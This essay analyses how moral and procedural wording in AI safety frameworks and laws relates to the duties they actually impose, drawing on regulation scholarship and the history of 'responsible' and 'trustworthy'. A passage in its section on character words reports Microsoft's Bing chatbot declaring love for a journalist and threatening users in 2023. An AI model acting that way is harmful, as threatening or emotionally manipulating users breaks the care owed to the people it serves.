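# Moral and procedural wording in AI safety frameworks, and what each requires

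## Moral words, procedural words and kinds of duty

An AI safety framework is a published document that sets out how people should develop or use artificial intelligence safely. Some frameworks are company policies, some are standards or codes that anyone may adopt, and some are laws. *What is AI Ethics?* (Alpsancar, 2023) reports that more than 80 sets of ethical guidelines for AI were already public in 2019. Binding laws, including the European Union's AI Act, have followed. Frameworks use moral words, such as "responsible" for developers and "trustworthy" and "safe" for their systems. They also use procedural words, such as "assess", "document", "publish", "review" and "comply", to set out how developers should handle risk.

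Critics suspect that developers' duties shrink as administrative language replaces moral language, so that a company that once had to avoid doing harm now only has to complete a report about it. The opposite view is that the older duties were too vague to enforce, and that named steps and thresholds make them enforceable. Or wording may have little effect by itself, because the companies and governments that want lighter duties also choose the words. Testing any of these explanations means measuring words and duties separately, which requires a few definitions.

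### Two vocabularies

Moral vocabulary consists of words that judge conduct or people as right or wrong, good or bad, such as *ethical*, *unjust*, *cruel*, and *responsible* in its ordinary sense. Philosophers divide these words into thin and thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that thin words, such as *right* and *bad*, evaluate while describing very little. Thick words both evaluate and describe. Calling an act selfish, for example, criticises it and also describes the person as having put herself ahead of others. Most of the moral words in AI frameworks are thick, and a drafter can expand the descriptive part of a thick word's meaning until no evaluation remains.

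Procedural vocabulary consists of words that name steps, documents and roles, such as *assess*, *document*, *publish*, *review* and *comply*. This definition leaves open whether the words do any harm. In *Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads*, Morar, Nystrom and Kay studied the ethics documents of technology companies and found a "compliance vocabulary", which they define as phrasing that moves responsibility for monitoring ethics from the company to someone or something else, such as the government or the AI itself. They may be right about the documents they read, but counting words under their definition can't show whether procedural wording shifts responsibility, because a phrase counts only if it already does. The definition would exclude a procedural instruction such as "Publish the test results by 1 March", which doesn't shift responsibility.

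Some legal phrases, such as "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk", fit neither list. They are evaluative standards, meaning legal tests that require a value judgement. To apply them, a court must decide how much risk is too much. They name no step to follow, but a careless word count would count them as procedural terms because they sound dry.

### Outcome, process and disclosure duties

An outcome duty requires a person to bring about or prevent a result, whatever steps they take. A process duty requires a person to carry out stated steps, whatever the result. A disclosure duty is a process duty to publish or report something.

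Scholars of regulation have long made much the same distinction. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a 2018 study of safety rules for hazardous industries in the United States, separates rules that require a means from rules that require an end. It also separates rules aimed at one link in a causal chain (micro) from rules aimed at the whole problem (macro). An order to install a particular type of valve is a micro-level means, and a cap on sulfur dioxide emissions is a micro-level end. An order to run a safety management programme is a macro-level means, and a duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards is a macro-level end. Disclosure counts as a means, at the micro level if it is meant to inform a customer and at the macro level if it is meant to make the firm notice its own part in the problem.

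When the concern is that duties are being reduced to paperwork, outright bans belong with the outcome duties, because paperwork doesn't excuse someone who does what is banned. The EU AI Act, for example, bans certain practices outright, including social scoring by governments. The National Academies would instead class an order to avoid an action as a means.

A duty about process can be as demanding as a duty about results. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice called the distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result useful but not impermeable, and held that neither type is inherently more onerous. An obligation of conduct in environmental law requires a state to use all the means it has.

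In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) defend process duties for AI because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for a regulator to fix the right design or result in advance. They cite two studies from other industries. One linked pollution-prevention planning laws in US states to lower toxic air emissions, and the other linked planning requirements in food safety to fewer foodborne illnesses. They add that such results are never guaranteed. The findings may also not carry over to general-purpose AI, because outsiders can count emissions and illnesses, while the harms from general-purpose AI can be hard even to specify, as Coglianese and Crum acknowledge.

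### Why the words do not settle the duty

Whether a rule uses moral or procedural words can vary independently of the kind of duty it imposes. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that advises patients on medication. Each cell in the table below contains an invented rule for the chatbot.

| | Outcome duty | Process duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral words** | "The company must not let its chatbot wrong the patients who rely on it." | "A responsible company must consult an ethics panel before each release." |
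| **Procedural words** | "To comply, the company must keep the audited rate of wrong doses below 1 in 10,000." | "The company must assess the rate of wrong doses, document it and publish the report." |

The ethics-panel rule uses moral language, but the company satisfies it by consulting the panel, even if every member objects to the release. The company can act in good faith throughout and still break the audited-rate rule, although that rule's wording is procedural.

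The wording of a duty, its kind and its specificity can vary independently, but this is easy to miss because discussions of AI regulation often change several of them at once. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the principle that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that developers must evaluate such systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. The rule replaces evaluative words with procedural ones, an outcome duty with a process duty, and a vague demand with a specific one. The paper discusses only specificity, which it treats as a spectrum. However, a process duty can also be vague, such as "take appropriate steps", and an outcome duty can be specific, such as a limit on the audited rate of wrong doses.

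Counting words therefore detects movement between the rows of the table but not between the columns. If the company's lawyers replaced the duty not to wrong patients with a duty to consult a panel, the text would sound just as moral, but the company would only have to consult the panel.

### "Responsible", "trustworthy" and "safe"

In conversation, *responsible*, *trustworthy* and *safe* are all moral words. A responsible person takes care beforehand and answers for what she did. *Trustworthy* ordinarily describes a person whose stable character warrants continuing confidence, according to *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026). Calling something *safe* requires a view about how much danger is acceptable, even though the word looks more factual than the other two. A philosophy project summarised on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, concluded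 that risk and safety are both thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once, and that their evaluative side does not threaten their objective side.

A drafter can keep any of these words but change what it means. Suppose a company policy defines a "responsible release" as one for which the safety committee has met and the chief executive has signed the assessment. A release could then count as responsible even if the committee warned against it. Similarly, *trustworthy* could come to mean "holding a current certificate", and *safe* "tested under Annex B".

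Philosophers have debated whether someone can accept a description without accepting the moral judgement that usually goes with it. Philippa Foot held that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, and so must condemn it. A common reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of *lewd*. A person can agree that something is an overt sexual display without condemning it, and if she uses the word *lewd* at all, she puts it in scare quotes. A stipulated definition in a policy has the same effect as scare quotes but is less visible, so readers still take *responsible* as praise even though the company is committed only to what the definition describes.

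*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes what is at least partly a case of this, though later evidence is needed to judge how far it has happened in practice. The European Commission's framework defines trustworthy AI by its lawfulness, ethical alignment and technical robustness. Audits, checklists and software have developed around such principles, including IBM's AI Fairness 360, which measures disparities between demographic groups. The paper objects that trust then becomes an outcome of regulatory conformity. The Commission's definition still has an openly moral component in "ethical alignment", so the procedural content comes mostly from these tools.

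*Aligned* is slightly different because it had less everyday moral meaning to begin with. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines aligned AI by how far a system's objectives and behaviour match "specified human intentions or values". A system that faithfully carries out a bad intention is aligned in this sense if someone specified that intention.

The label can also mislead in the other direction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises its AI Risk Management Framework around "Trustworthy AI". *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* argues that this wording steers people towards certifying a system once, as if writing a character reference, when they should keep checking its outputs. But Coglianese and Crum describe the same framework as a repeated cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. Those steps are better evidence of what following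 the framework involves than the connotations of "trustworthy".

### One hiring tool under three rules

An invented case with numbers makes the differences concrete. An employer uses an AI tool to choose applicants for interview. The tool selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. Consider three rules that might apply:

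- the justice rule: "Do not discriminate unjustly."
- the ratio rule: "The ratio must be at least 0.8."
- the publication rule: "Calculate and publish the ratio."

The employer has broken the ratio rule, and anyone can check this with a calculator. Interviewing two more women would have met the rule, since 40 / 50 is 0.8, and so would interviewing three fewer men, since 0.38 / 0.47 is about 0.81. The employer can therefore comply without interviewing any more women, which shows that the value of an outcome duty depends on the outcome it specifies.

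The employer meets the publication rule by posting 0.76 on its website, and would also meet it by posting 0.30. The National Academies note that disclosure can push firms to do better for fear of unwanted attention, but the duty to publish does not require any improvement. New York City's hiring-audit law relies heavily on this kind of disclosure.

Somebody has to judge whether a ratio of 0.76 breaches the justice rule, and two honest judges could disagree. They would want to know what the tool scored and whether it matters for the job. A test of lifting strength for warehouse work might justify the gap, but a penalty for career breaks probably would not. The gap could also be due to chance. By the usual normal approximation, a tool with no tendency to favour either sex would still produce a gap at least this wide in about 9% of such batches. The justice rule and the ratio rule each catch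 conduct that the other allows. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 could breach the justice rule by rejecting every pregnant applicant, while an employer at 0.76 might fail the ratio rule and still be blameless.

The figure of 0.8 comes from American employment law. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule dates from 1978, and the guidelines for federal contractors were still in the government's online edition of the code in June 2026 (eCFR, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 1978). The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) addressed adverse impact from AI selection tools in its guidance *Title VII and AI* (2023). Under the real rule, a low ratio is evidence of discrimination that can be disputed,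 whereas under the invented rule it would settle the question.

Rewriting the rules in another tone doesn't change these results. Under the rule "A decent employer owes it to applicants to calculate and publish the ratio", an employer still only has to calculate and publish the ratio.

### Five questions for measuring narrowing

Narrowing is a change that leaves a framework forbidding or demanding less, binding fewer parties, or leaving the judgement to the party under the duty. To look for it, one can put the same five questions to the text before and after the change:

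1. What does it forbid or require?
2. Whom does it bind?
3. Where does the threshold lie?
4. Who judges whether the party has met it?
5. What follows a breach?

The questions are a plain version of the Institutional Grammar, a method for breaking written rules into parts. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) divides a rule into an actor, a word such as *must* or *may*, an action and its object, the conditions, and an "or else". Frantz (2025), in *IG Parser*, analyzes a sentence stating that an officer who observes or learns of a violation must fine the violator and report him to the authority. The officer is the actor, fining and reporting are the actions, and the violation is the condition. The sentence has no "or else", so it doesn't specify what happens to an officer who fails to act.

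*Institutional AI* (2026) uses a scheme from the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom in which an actor, an action and a condition make up a strategy. Adding *must* turns the strategy into a norm, and adding a consequence as well turns it into a rule. All three hiring "rules" above are only norms, because they state no consequence, and they do not name the actor either. Alpsancar finds the same gaps in codes of AI ethics, which often leave open who must follow them, what following them means in practice, and what happens to someone who does not. If a document leaves one of the five questions unanswered, that is therefore a finding about the document.

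The fourth question, who judges, is separate because the grammar has no separate place for the judge. Two clauses can be identical except that one has "reasonable in the developer's view" and the other has "reasonable in the court's view".

Frantz distinguishes statements that regulate conduct from statements that constitute something, such as a definition. The invented definition of a "responsible release" is constitutive, and a drafter could change what the company owes by rewriting it, without changing any *must*. Clauses that merely create committees and offices can make a framework look more demanding than it is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) addresses this by counting such a clause only if it serves an identifiable duty, such as assessment or reporting, in the same law. Coding every sentence in full is not always worth the labour.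 *Governance in Practice* (2026), for example, compares the written rules of open-source software projects under only four headings adapted from the grammar.

A drafter can narrow the ratio rule without replacing a moral word with a procedural one. The rule at first binds all employers, has an outside auditor decide whether they comply, and carries a fine. Limiting it to employers with more than 500 staff would bind fewer parties. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would demand less, and the tool at 0.76 would pass. Letting each employer decide whether it has complied would take that decision away from the auditor. Removing the fine is a less clear case of narrowing, because the rule would demand as much as before, but it would become a norm again and employers would lose a reason to obey it.

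Real amendments often strengthen a rule in some respects and weaken it in others. Suppose that a legislature replaces the justice rule, which bound every employer and carried no penalty, with a ratio rule that binds only large employers and carries a fine. Applicants gain a fixed threshold and a penalty for violations, but they lose all protection at small firms and, at large firms, protection against any injustice that leaves the ratio above 0.8. The five answers have to stay separate in such a case, because there is no common measure for weighing the added fine against the lost coverage of small firms.

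## Theories of how wording could change a duty

People who agree on how the five answers changed between versions of a framework can still disagree about why. According to the narrowing account, procedural wording itself shrinks the duty, because people come to treat the paperwork as the duty. According to the specification account, procedural wording makes vague duties enforceable. In the common-cause account, lobbying, fear of lawsuits or party politics shapes both the wording and the duty. Most of these ideas are older than AI frameworks, and much of the evidence comes from employers, factories and meat plants.

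### Narrowing: how a procedure can replace a duty

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations keep many plans, offices and evaluation procedures for legitimacy, even though these do little for the work. An organisation with the structures that funders and regulators expect looks well run, which brings it money and protection even if the structures are useless. Since the structures often get in the way of the work, the organisation lets its actual work diverge from them and avoids checking the difference too closely, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

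In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out that a company can follow its policy faithfully without getting the result the policy was for. An AI developer has a gap between policy and practice if it skips the tests its policy requires, and a gap between practice and result if it runs every test but the tests are too weak to detect the danger. An auditor who checks only whether the tests took place will miss the second gap.

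Michael Power, an accounting scholar, thought auditing tends towards this kind of check. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) describes the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors can rarely observe the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling quality, and the organisation learns to leave records that an auditor can examine. Power called such audits rituals because they reassure people whether or not the work improves. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more audits. He also worried that some audits do change the work, by drawing effort towards whatever the auditor counts.

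Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, extended the argument from organisations to the law itself. She studied Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, and argued that employers ended up supplying the meaning that courts gave the ban. She called this legal endogeneity. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, sets out her account in six stages:

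1. The legislature passes a vague law. Title VII does not define discrimination or tell employers how to avoid it.
2. Personnel managers and company lawyers work out what the law means for their employer, and they frame the problem as the risk of a lawsuit.
3. They build visible structures to reduce that risk, such as anti-discrimination policies, diversity offices and grievance procedures. Professionals copy one another, so the structures spread.
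4. The structures become the place where people apply the law. An employee with a complaint goes to a company officer, and an in-house team judges it with few of the protections a court would give her.
5. The company uses the structures to resist claims. Argument moves from whether the employer discriminated to whether its procedure was in order.
6. Courts defer. Judges begin by mentioning the structures, then treat them as evidence, and eventually accept the mere presence of some of them as proof that the employer did not discriminate.

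Two Supreme Court cases on sexual harassment contributed to this. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Court held that having a grievance procedure did not by itself protect an employer from liability, but suggested that a better procedure might have helped. *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998) turned that suggestion into a formal defence. The defence is demanding as written, since it requires both that the employer took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the remedies offered. "Reasonable care" is an evaluative standard, and the deference Edelman describes occurs when a judge treats having a policy as enough to meet it.

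Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the last stage on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures over the period. They were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little clout, and when the legal theory required judges to rule on organisational features they could not observe. The opinions are good evidence of how judges reasoned, but they can't establish how much discrimination took place at the employers that won, and the sample omits disputes that settled before a judge wrote an opinion.

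On Edelman's account, the practical duty under Title VII shrank towards having a policy, without Congress having to rewrite the ban on discrimination. Comparing successive versions of the statute, or counting its moral words, would not have revealed the change. Her account also starts with the law's vagueness, which supporters of specific rules regard as the real cause.

Waldman replies that procedural rules are also partly responsible. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software, and he argues that privacy law is changing as Title VII did. Some of its requirements, such as "privacy by design" (considering privacy from the start of a product's development), are so unclear that company staff decide what they mean. The clear rules are often so procedural that software can generate the compliance records. In his earlier fieldwork, engineers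 at some companies made privacy decisions ad hoc and put speed first, even though the companies had earnest privacy officers. Waldman considers the change in privacy law incomplete, although some statutes and regulatory orders already accept companies' compliance structures as evidence that they follow the law.

In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), the privacy lawyer Al Gidari called it false to conclude that privacy assessments aren't working. He has a point, because Waldman's interviews show how professionals understand their task but include no comparable companies that did no assessments. They therefore don't show how much worse users' privacy would have been without the assessments.

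### Specification: how a procedure can make a duty enforceable

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that broad moral principles do not bind AI developers as they bind doctors. Medical ethics also rests on broad principles, but doctors have institutions that give those principles force. According to de Laat's summary of the comparison in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021), the AI field lacks common values, professional norms of good practice, tools for turning principles into practice, and mechanisms of accountability.

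Each of these makes a practical difference. A doctor who neglects a patient may face a licensing board and a malpractice suit, and other doctors can testify about what competent care would have been. A developer that promises "fair" AI usually faces no such board, and two developers can both claim to have kept the promise while building systems that treat the same applicant differently. If the developer replaces the promise with a named test and a named reviewer, the public may lose no protection that anyone could have enforced. But a written procedure can supply only some of what Mittelstadt found missing. It can provide a tool and perhaps a way to hold someone accountable, but it can't give developers common values.

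In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) ask when a regulator should require firms to plan, rather than to achieve a set result or use a particular technology. If the government can measure results cheaply, it can require a result and let firms decide how to achieve it. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can find a good method and require all of them to use it. If results are hard to measure and firms differ, it can do neither, and the firms know far more than the government about their own risks. Requiring them to plan makes them use that knowledge. It can also uncover improvements that would have paid for themselves but that no manager had thought worth the cost of looking for.

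Planning duties differ a great deal, as two US examples show. Federal food safety rules require meat processors to identify the points where they can control contamination, set a limit at each point, monitor it, correct failures and keep records. Inspectors can read the plan and take their own samples. A firm breaks the rules if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food, so it has a duty over the outcome as well as the plan. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a reduction plan and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but it does not require them to carry out the plan, and the public cannot read it.

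Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless the regulator can make them take public goals seriously. A harder problem is that courts may be most likely to accept a plan in place of the result under the same conditions that justify a planning duty. Coglianese and Lazer recommend planning duties where outsiders struggle to measure results, and Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most deferential where they could not observe what they had to rule on.

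### Whether planning duties have changed outcomes

There is some evidence that planning duties work. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared manufacturing plants in the 14 US states that adopted pollution-prevention planning laws in the 1990s with plants in states that did not. The data covered just over 31,000 plants, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on the project that produced the study. The total weight of toxic chemicals released fell more at plants under the planning laws, and those plants were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

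This evidence has two weaknesses. States chose whether to adopt these laws, and those concerned enough about pollution to pass one may also have pressured their plants in other ways. Plants also reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used in amounts above a threshold. Suppose a plant just over the threshold releases 900 pounds of a solvent, then uses slightly less and no longer has to report. Its recorded releases fall by 900 pounds, even if it still releases 850. Stavins and Miller report that this effect may account for up to 40% of the observed decline in Massachusetts. At least 60% of the decline would remain, though the planning law need not have caused all of it.

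Stricter monitoring doesn't necessarily solve the reporting problem. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention programmes, concludes that monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A rise in reported releases might mean only that plants were reporting more honestly.

Food safety has an outcome that is harder to manipulate, because a laboratory can test a meat sample for *Salmonella*. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service attributed about a third of the reduction in positive samples at meat and poultry plants to process regulations, and about two-thirds to actions that managers chose themselves. In about a quarter of plants, regulation accounted for half or more of the plant's process control. So process duties can reduce contamination,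 but how much they do varies a lot from plant to plant.

### Common cause: when interests change both

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want, and that it then operates mainly for their benefit. If he was right, procedural wording may be a by-product of industry lobbying for weaker duties. Suppose a bill says developers "must not release dangerous systems", and an industry coalition persuades the sponsor to require only that they "publish a risk assessment". The new duty is weaker and its wording is procedural, but the same duty would be just as weak if it were written in moral words.

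Liability can have the same effect. A company's lawyers may delete a promise to "do no harm" because a plaintiff could quote it in court, and cut back the underlying commitment for the same reason.

Some of the evidence for narrowing also fits this account. Waldman cites research finding that legislators sometimes leave statutes vague on purpose to reach a compromise. He lists judicial politics among the reasons for deference, and notes that judges and legislators often come from industry or have represented it. After *Meritor* and *Faragher*, employers had a clear financial reason to write harassment policies, whatever the statute's wording.

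The strictest version of the common-cause account, on which wording has no effect, is hard to believe. Companies pay lawyers to argue over single words, and they would have little reason to do so if courts and the public ignored those words. An interest group might use wording to get the duty it wants, for example because voters would notice a repeal but not a redefinition. The disagreement is then about whether the group could have got the same duty with different wording.

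### Testing the charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse technology companies of "ethics washing" when they think the companies profess ethics for show. The term comes from "greenwashing". The legal scholar Elettra Bietti, quoted by de Laat, defines it as the "self-interested adoption of appearances of ethical behaviour". Critics who use the term usually also accuse the company of hoping to weaken or delay regulation.

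De Laat tested the charge of mere ethics washing on 24 companies that built their own AI and had publicly committed to principles for it. He searched the web for what they had done since. Fourteen had published no concrete steps in governance, and two had only diversified their teams. The other eight had set up some combination of ethics committees, review boards and advisory groups. Half of the 24 had produced no training materials or software tools for responsible AI. Google, Microsoft and IBM stood out for training staff and releasing free tools for detecting bias, explaining a model's outputs and protecting data. De Laat concluded that the charge did not apply to those three.

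His figures support part of the charge against many of the others, though a company can do things that it doesn't publish. It seems right to clear the three leaders of having done nothing, but that shows less about what they were obliged to do. Publishing a bias-detection tool does not oblige a company to use it on its own products, or to withhold a product that fails. None of the three had a standing group of outside advisers at the time, so each company judged its own conduct. The study dates from 2021 and left out OpenAI, which had only recently begun selling products, so it is weak evidence about today's frontier developers.

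The evidence on motive is mixed. About ten of the companies publicly called for government regulation, which counts against the theory that they wanted none. But most of them wanted it focused on high-risk uses, and a company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to ask for rules it can accept.

Ethics washing combines many moral words with small duties, which also complicates the simple story that moral words protect people and procedural words excuse companies. Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy* (2026) extends the criticism to binding law. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows the official technical standards for high-risk systems is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Unver objects that industry and technical experts dominate the bodies that write the standards, and that ethical choices about acceptable risk become matters of technical compliance.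 Because the Act is enforceable, his objection is more about who judges than about empty promises. He accepts that the Act improves safety and reliability.

### The reverse criticism: character words can misdirect oversight

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, from September 2026, argues that describing an AI system as if it had a character does not point people towards the right thing, contrary to what defenders of moral vocabulary tend to assume. When a person behaves well in many different situations, we take it as some evidence of a stable character, and so of how she will behave in a new one. The paper holds that an AI system's good record is not evidence of how it will behave outside the conditions that produced that record. An organisation that gives an AI agent wider permissions after months of good behaviour, as it would promote a dependable employee, may be relying on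 evidence that does not apply to the new conditions.

The paper's main example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 declared love for a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft said long conversations confused the model. It limited their length and offered a choice of "tones". The paper suggests that describing the problem statistically, as outputs drifting from their expected range, would have made other remedies easier to see, such as software to detect the drift and filters independent of the model. It concedes that it cannot show different wording would have led to different engineering. Limiting the length of conversations made sense under either description.

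Its reading of the EU AI Act is less convincing. The Act bans companies and people from placing on the market, putting into service or using systems that use "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and it covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. This weakens the paper's objection that the wording treats software as if it had intentions. The article that requires systems to "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity also requires an appropriate level of each, which answers the paper's objection that a system could comply by being consistently wrong.

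The narrower point about track records still holds despite these objections, and it supports procedural wording for systems. The paper proposes replacing "perform consistently" with documented performance measures that stay within stated tolerances. It gives no reason to stop using moral words for developers, who can bear responsibility, and it calls for a named person to answer for every output. It also warns that an organisation could adopt the new vocabulary without building the controls, which would be another case of decoupling.

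### Observations that would separate the accounts

All three accounts allow for a framework that grows more procedural while its duties shrink, so finding one settles little. They differ about other cases:

| What happens | Narrowing predicts | Specification predicts | Common cause predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording turns procedural while lobbying, liability and politics stay the same | The duty shrinks as people apply it | Breaches become easier to prove | Little changes |
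| Moral wording stays while industry gains influence | The duty holds up better than under procedural wording | The duty stays hard to enforce | The duty shrinks anyway |
| A company files a complete but careless risk assessment | Regulators and courts accept it | They reject it and can point to the fault | Their response depends on political pressure, under either wording |
| Outsiders measure the harm after a planning duty takes effect | Files grow and harm does not fall | Harm falls, especially where inspectors verify the plans | Harm follows political pressure, whatever the wording |

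The careless assessment is probably the most useful case for telling narrowing from specification, because it tests whether anyone looks past the document. Interviews with corporate ethics staff can help by revealing whether they consider the job done once the document is filed.

Narrowing and specification can also both apply to the same amendment, if the new law requires less but someone will now enforce it. The disagreement is then about whether the public has gained, which depends on how much the old duty benefited the public without enforcement.

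The common-cause theory is harder to test because legislatures rarely change wording while the interests involved stay the same. The order of the changes, which successive drafts of a bill often record, offers some help. If the sponsors dropped the duty in March and the procedural wording first appeared in May, the wording did not cause the drop. A common cause is a much weaker explanation if the wording came first and the duty shrank only as courts and companies applied that wording, with no new lobbying or liability in between.

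## How "responsible", "trustworthy", "safe" and "aligned" spread

Wording can change what developers must do only if it arrives before the change. The documents that brought "responsible", "trustworthy", "safe" and "aligned" into AI frameworks show when each word arrived, and that people meant quite different things by it as it spread.

### "Responsible": from professionals to products

Computing societies applied "responsible" to their members, in the sense of people who answered for their own work, long before anyone applied it to AI. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966. Under its 1992 code, members were to avoid harm to others and could be expelled for gross misconduct. In the early 1980s, computer scientists in California who feared the growing role of computers in nuclear war founded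 Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility.

European research policy gave "responsible" another meaning. From 2014 the European Commission promoted "responsible research and innovation" through Horizon 2020, its research funding programme. *Unravelling Responsible AI* (Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers, companies and the public were supposed to work together throughout a project so that both the process and its results suited society's values. They were to anticipate the project's effects, reflect on their own aims, include other people and respond to what they said. The ideal is moral, but almost everything it requires is procedural. It also spreads responsibility over everyone involved, which makes it harder to say who failed when a project does harm.

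Tollon and Vallor (2025) date the label "Responsible AI" to 2017 in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a history of the field from a British research programme. They call it a "reassuring-sounding banner" under which AI companies and consulting firms researched how to make products meet public expectations such as fairness, safety and privacy. Google, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, PwC and Accenture all wrote principles, then used them to design ethics reviews, risk assessments and product tests. Governments soon adopted the label for their national AI strategies.

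By then "responsible" often described the technology itself. This is odd if the word means answering for one's actions, because a product can't do that. Tollon and Vallor find that people now use "Responsible AI" for a research field, an aim of governance, a kind of product and a community of interested parties. Academic usage also varies. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues searched for systematic reviews on the subject published between 2013 and May 2024, and kept 12 of 555 candidates. Five never explained what they meant by responsible AI or by responsibility in connection with AI. The others variously meant accountability, a company's social commitments, or sensible behaviour by users. The sample is small and includes reviews on dentistry and school teaching, so it is better evidence of loose academic usage than of what companies meant.

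Management standards made the word "responsible" more specific. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of June 2022 turned the company's principles into numbered goals for its engineers, beginning with an impact assessment. In December 2023 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which is meant to help organisations develop, provide or use AI "responsibly". It requires a management system with a policy, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and regular review by senior managers, and an organisation can be certified for having one. Unlike the professional of 1992, who had to avoid harm, a certified organisation has to show how it manages the possibility of harm. But an auditor visits the organisation, whereas the professional society rarely checked on its members.

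In 2025, "responsible" appeared in the titles of two American state laws, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. The Texas law bans, among other things, AI systems built with the aim of encouraging people to harm themselves. The New York law mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

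Companies have also kept using "responsible" after dropping some of the commitments they made under that word. Tollon and Vallor report that Microsoft, Meta, Twitter and Google DeepMind eliminated responsible-AI teams once the race to sell generative AI began. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, but the principles that replaced it include the heading "Responsible development and deployment".

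### "Trustworthy" before AI

In computer security, "trusted" and "trustworthy" were engineering terms. Manufacturers submitted systems to be graded under the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, published in 1983. *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report by the US National Research Council's Committee on Information Systems Trustworthiness, called a networked system trustworthy if it "does what is required" despite accidents, users' mistakes and hostile attacks, and does nothing else. This definition includes no moral requirement, so a network that reliably carried out a fraudster's requirements would qualify.

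The committee also explained why companies were slow to build such systems. Customers can tell whether a system is reliable, so the market rewards reliability. They find security much harder to judge, and vendors who add it risk releasing their product late and making it harder to use.

Microsoft made the term famous. On 15 January 2002, after a year of damaging computer viruses, Bill Gates told all employees that "Trustworthy Computing" was the company's highest priority. His memo, printed in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), compared the goal to electricity, water and telephones, which people use without worrying whether they will work. He named availability, security and privacy as its main parts. He went beyond the 1999 definition by including privacy, because he wanted users to control how others used their data. He also told engineers to fix a security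 problem rather than add a feature if they had to choose.

Within days of Gates's memo, the security specialists Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack raised a problem that would recur with AI. In Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), they called trustworthiness a worthy goal but said that progress towards it is harder to judge than progress on a list of features. Gates also mixed trustworthiness with trust, although a company can win trust it doesn't deserve. He worried about Microsoft's reputation as well as its code, and the company's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) describes the aim as "customer security, and ultimately customer trust".

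### The European guidelines of 2019

In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, Freiman (2022) credits a European document with making the phrase "trustworthy AI" popular, but could not find out who first used it. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer groups, and gave them nine months to write ethical guidelines for AI. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives an inside account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

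The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) combined commercial and moral aims. It proposed using ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI" that would protect people, and argued that trust would speed up adoption. It split trustworthy AI into technical reliability and an "ethical purpose", which covered both obeying the law and respecting moral values.

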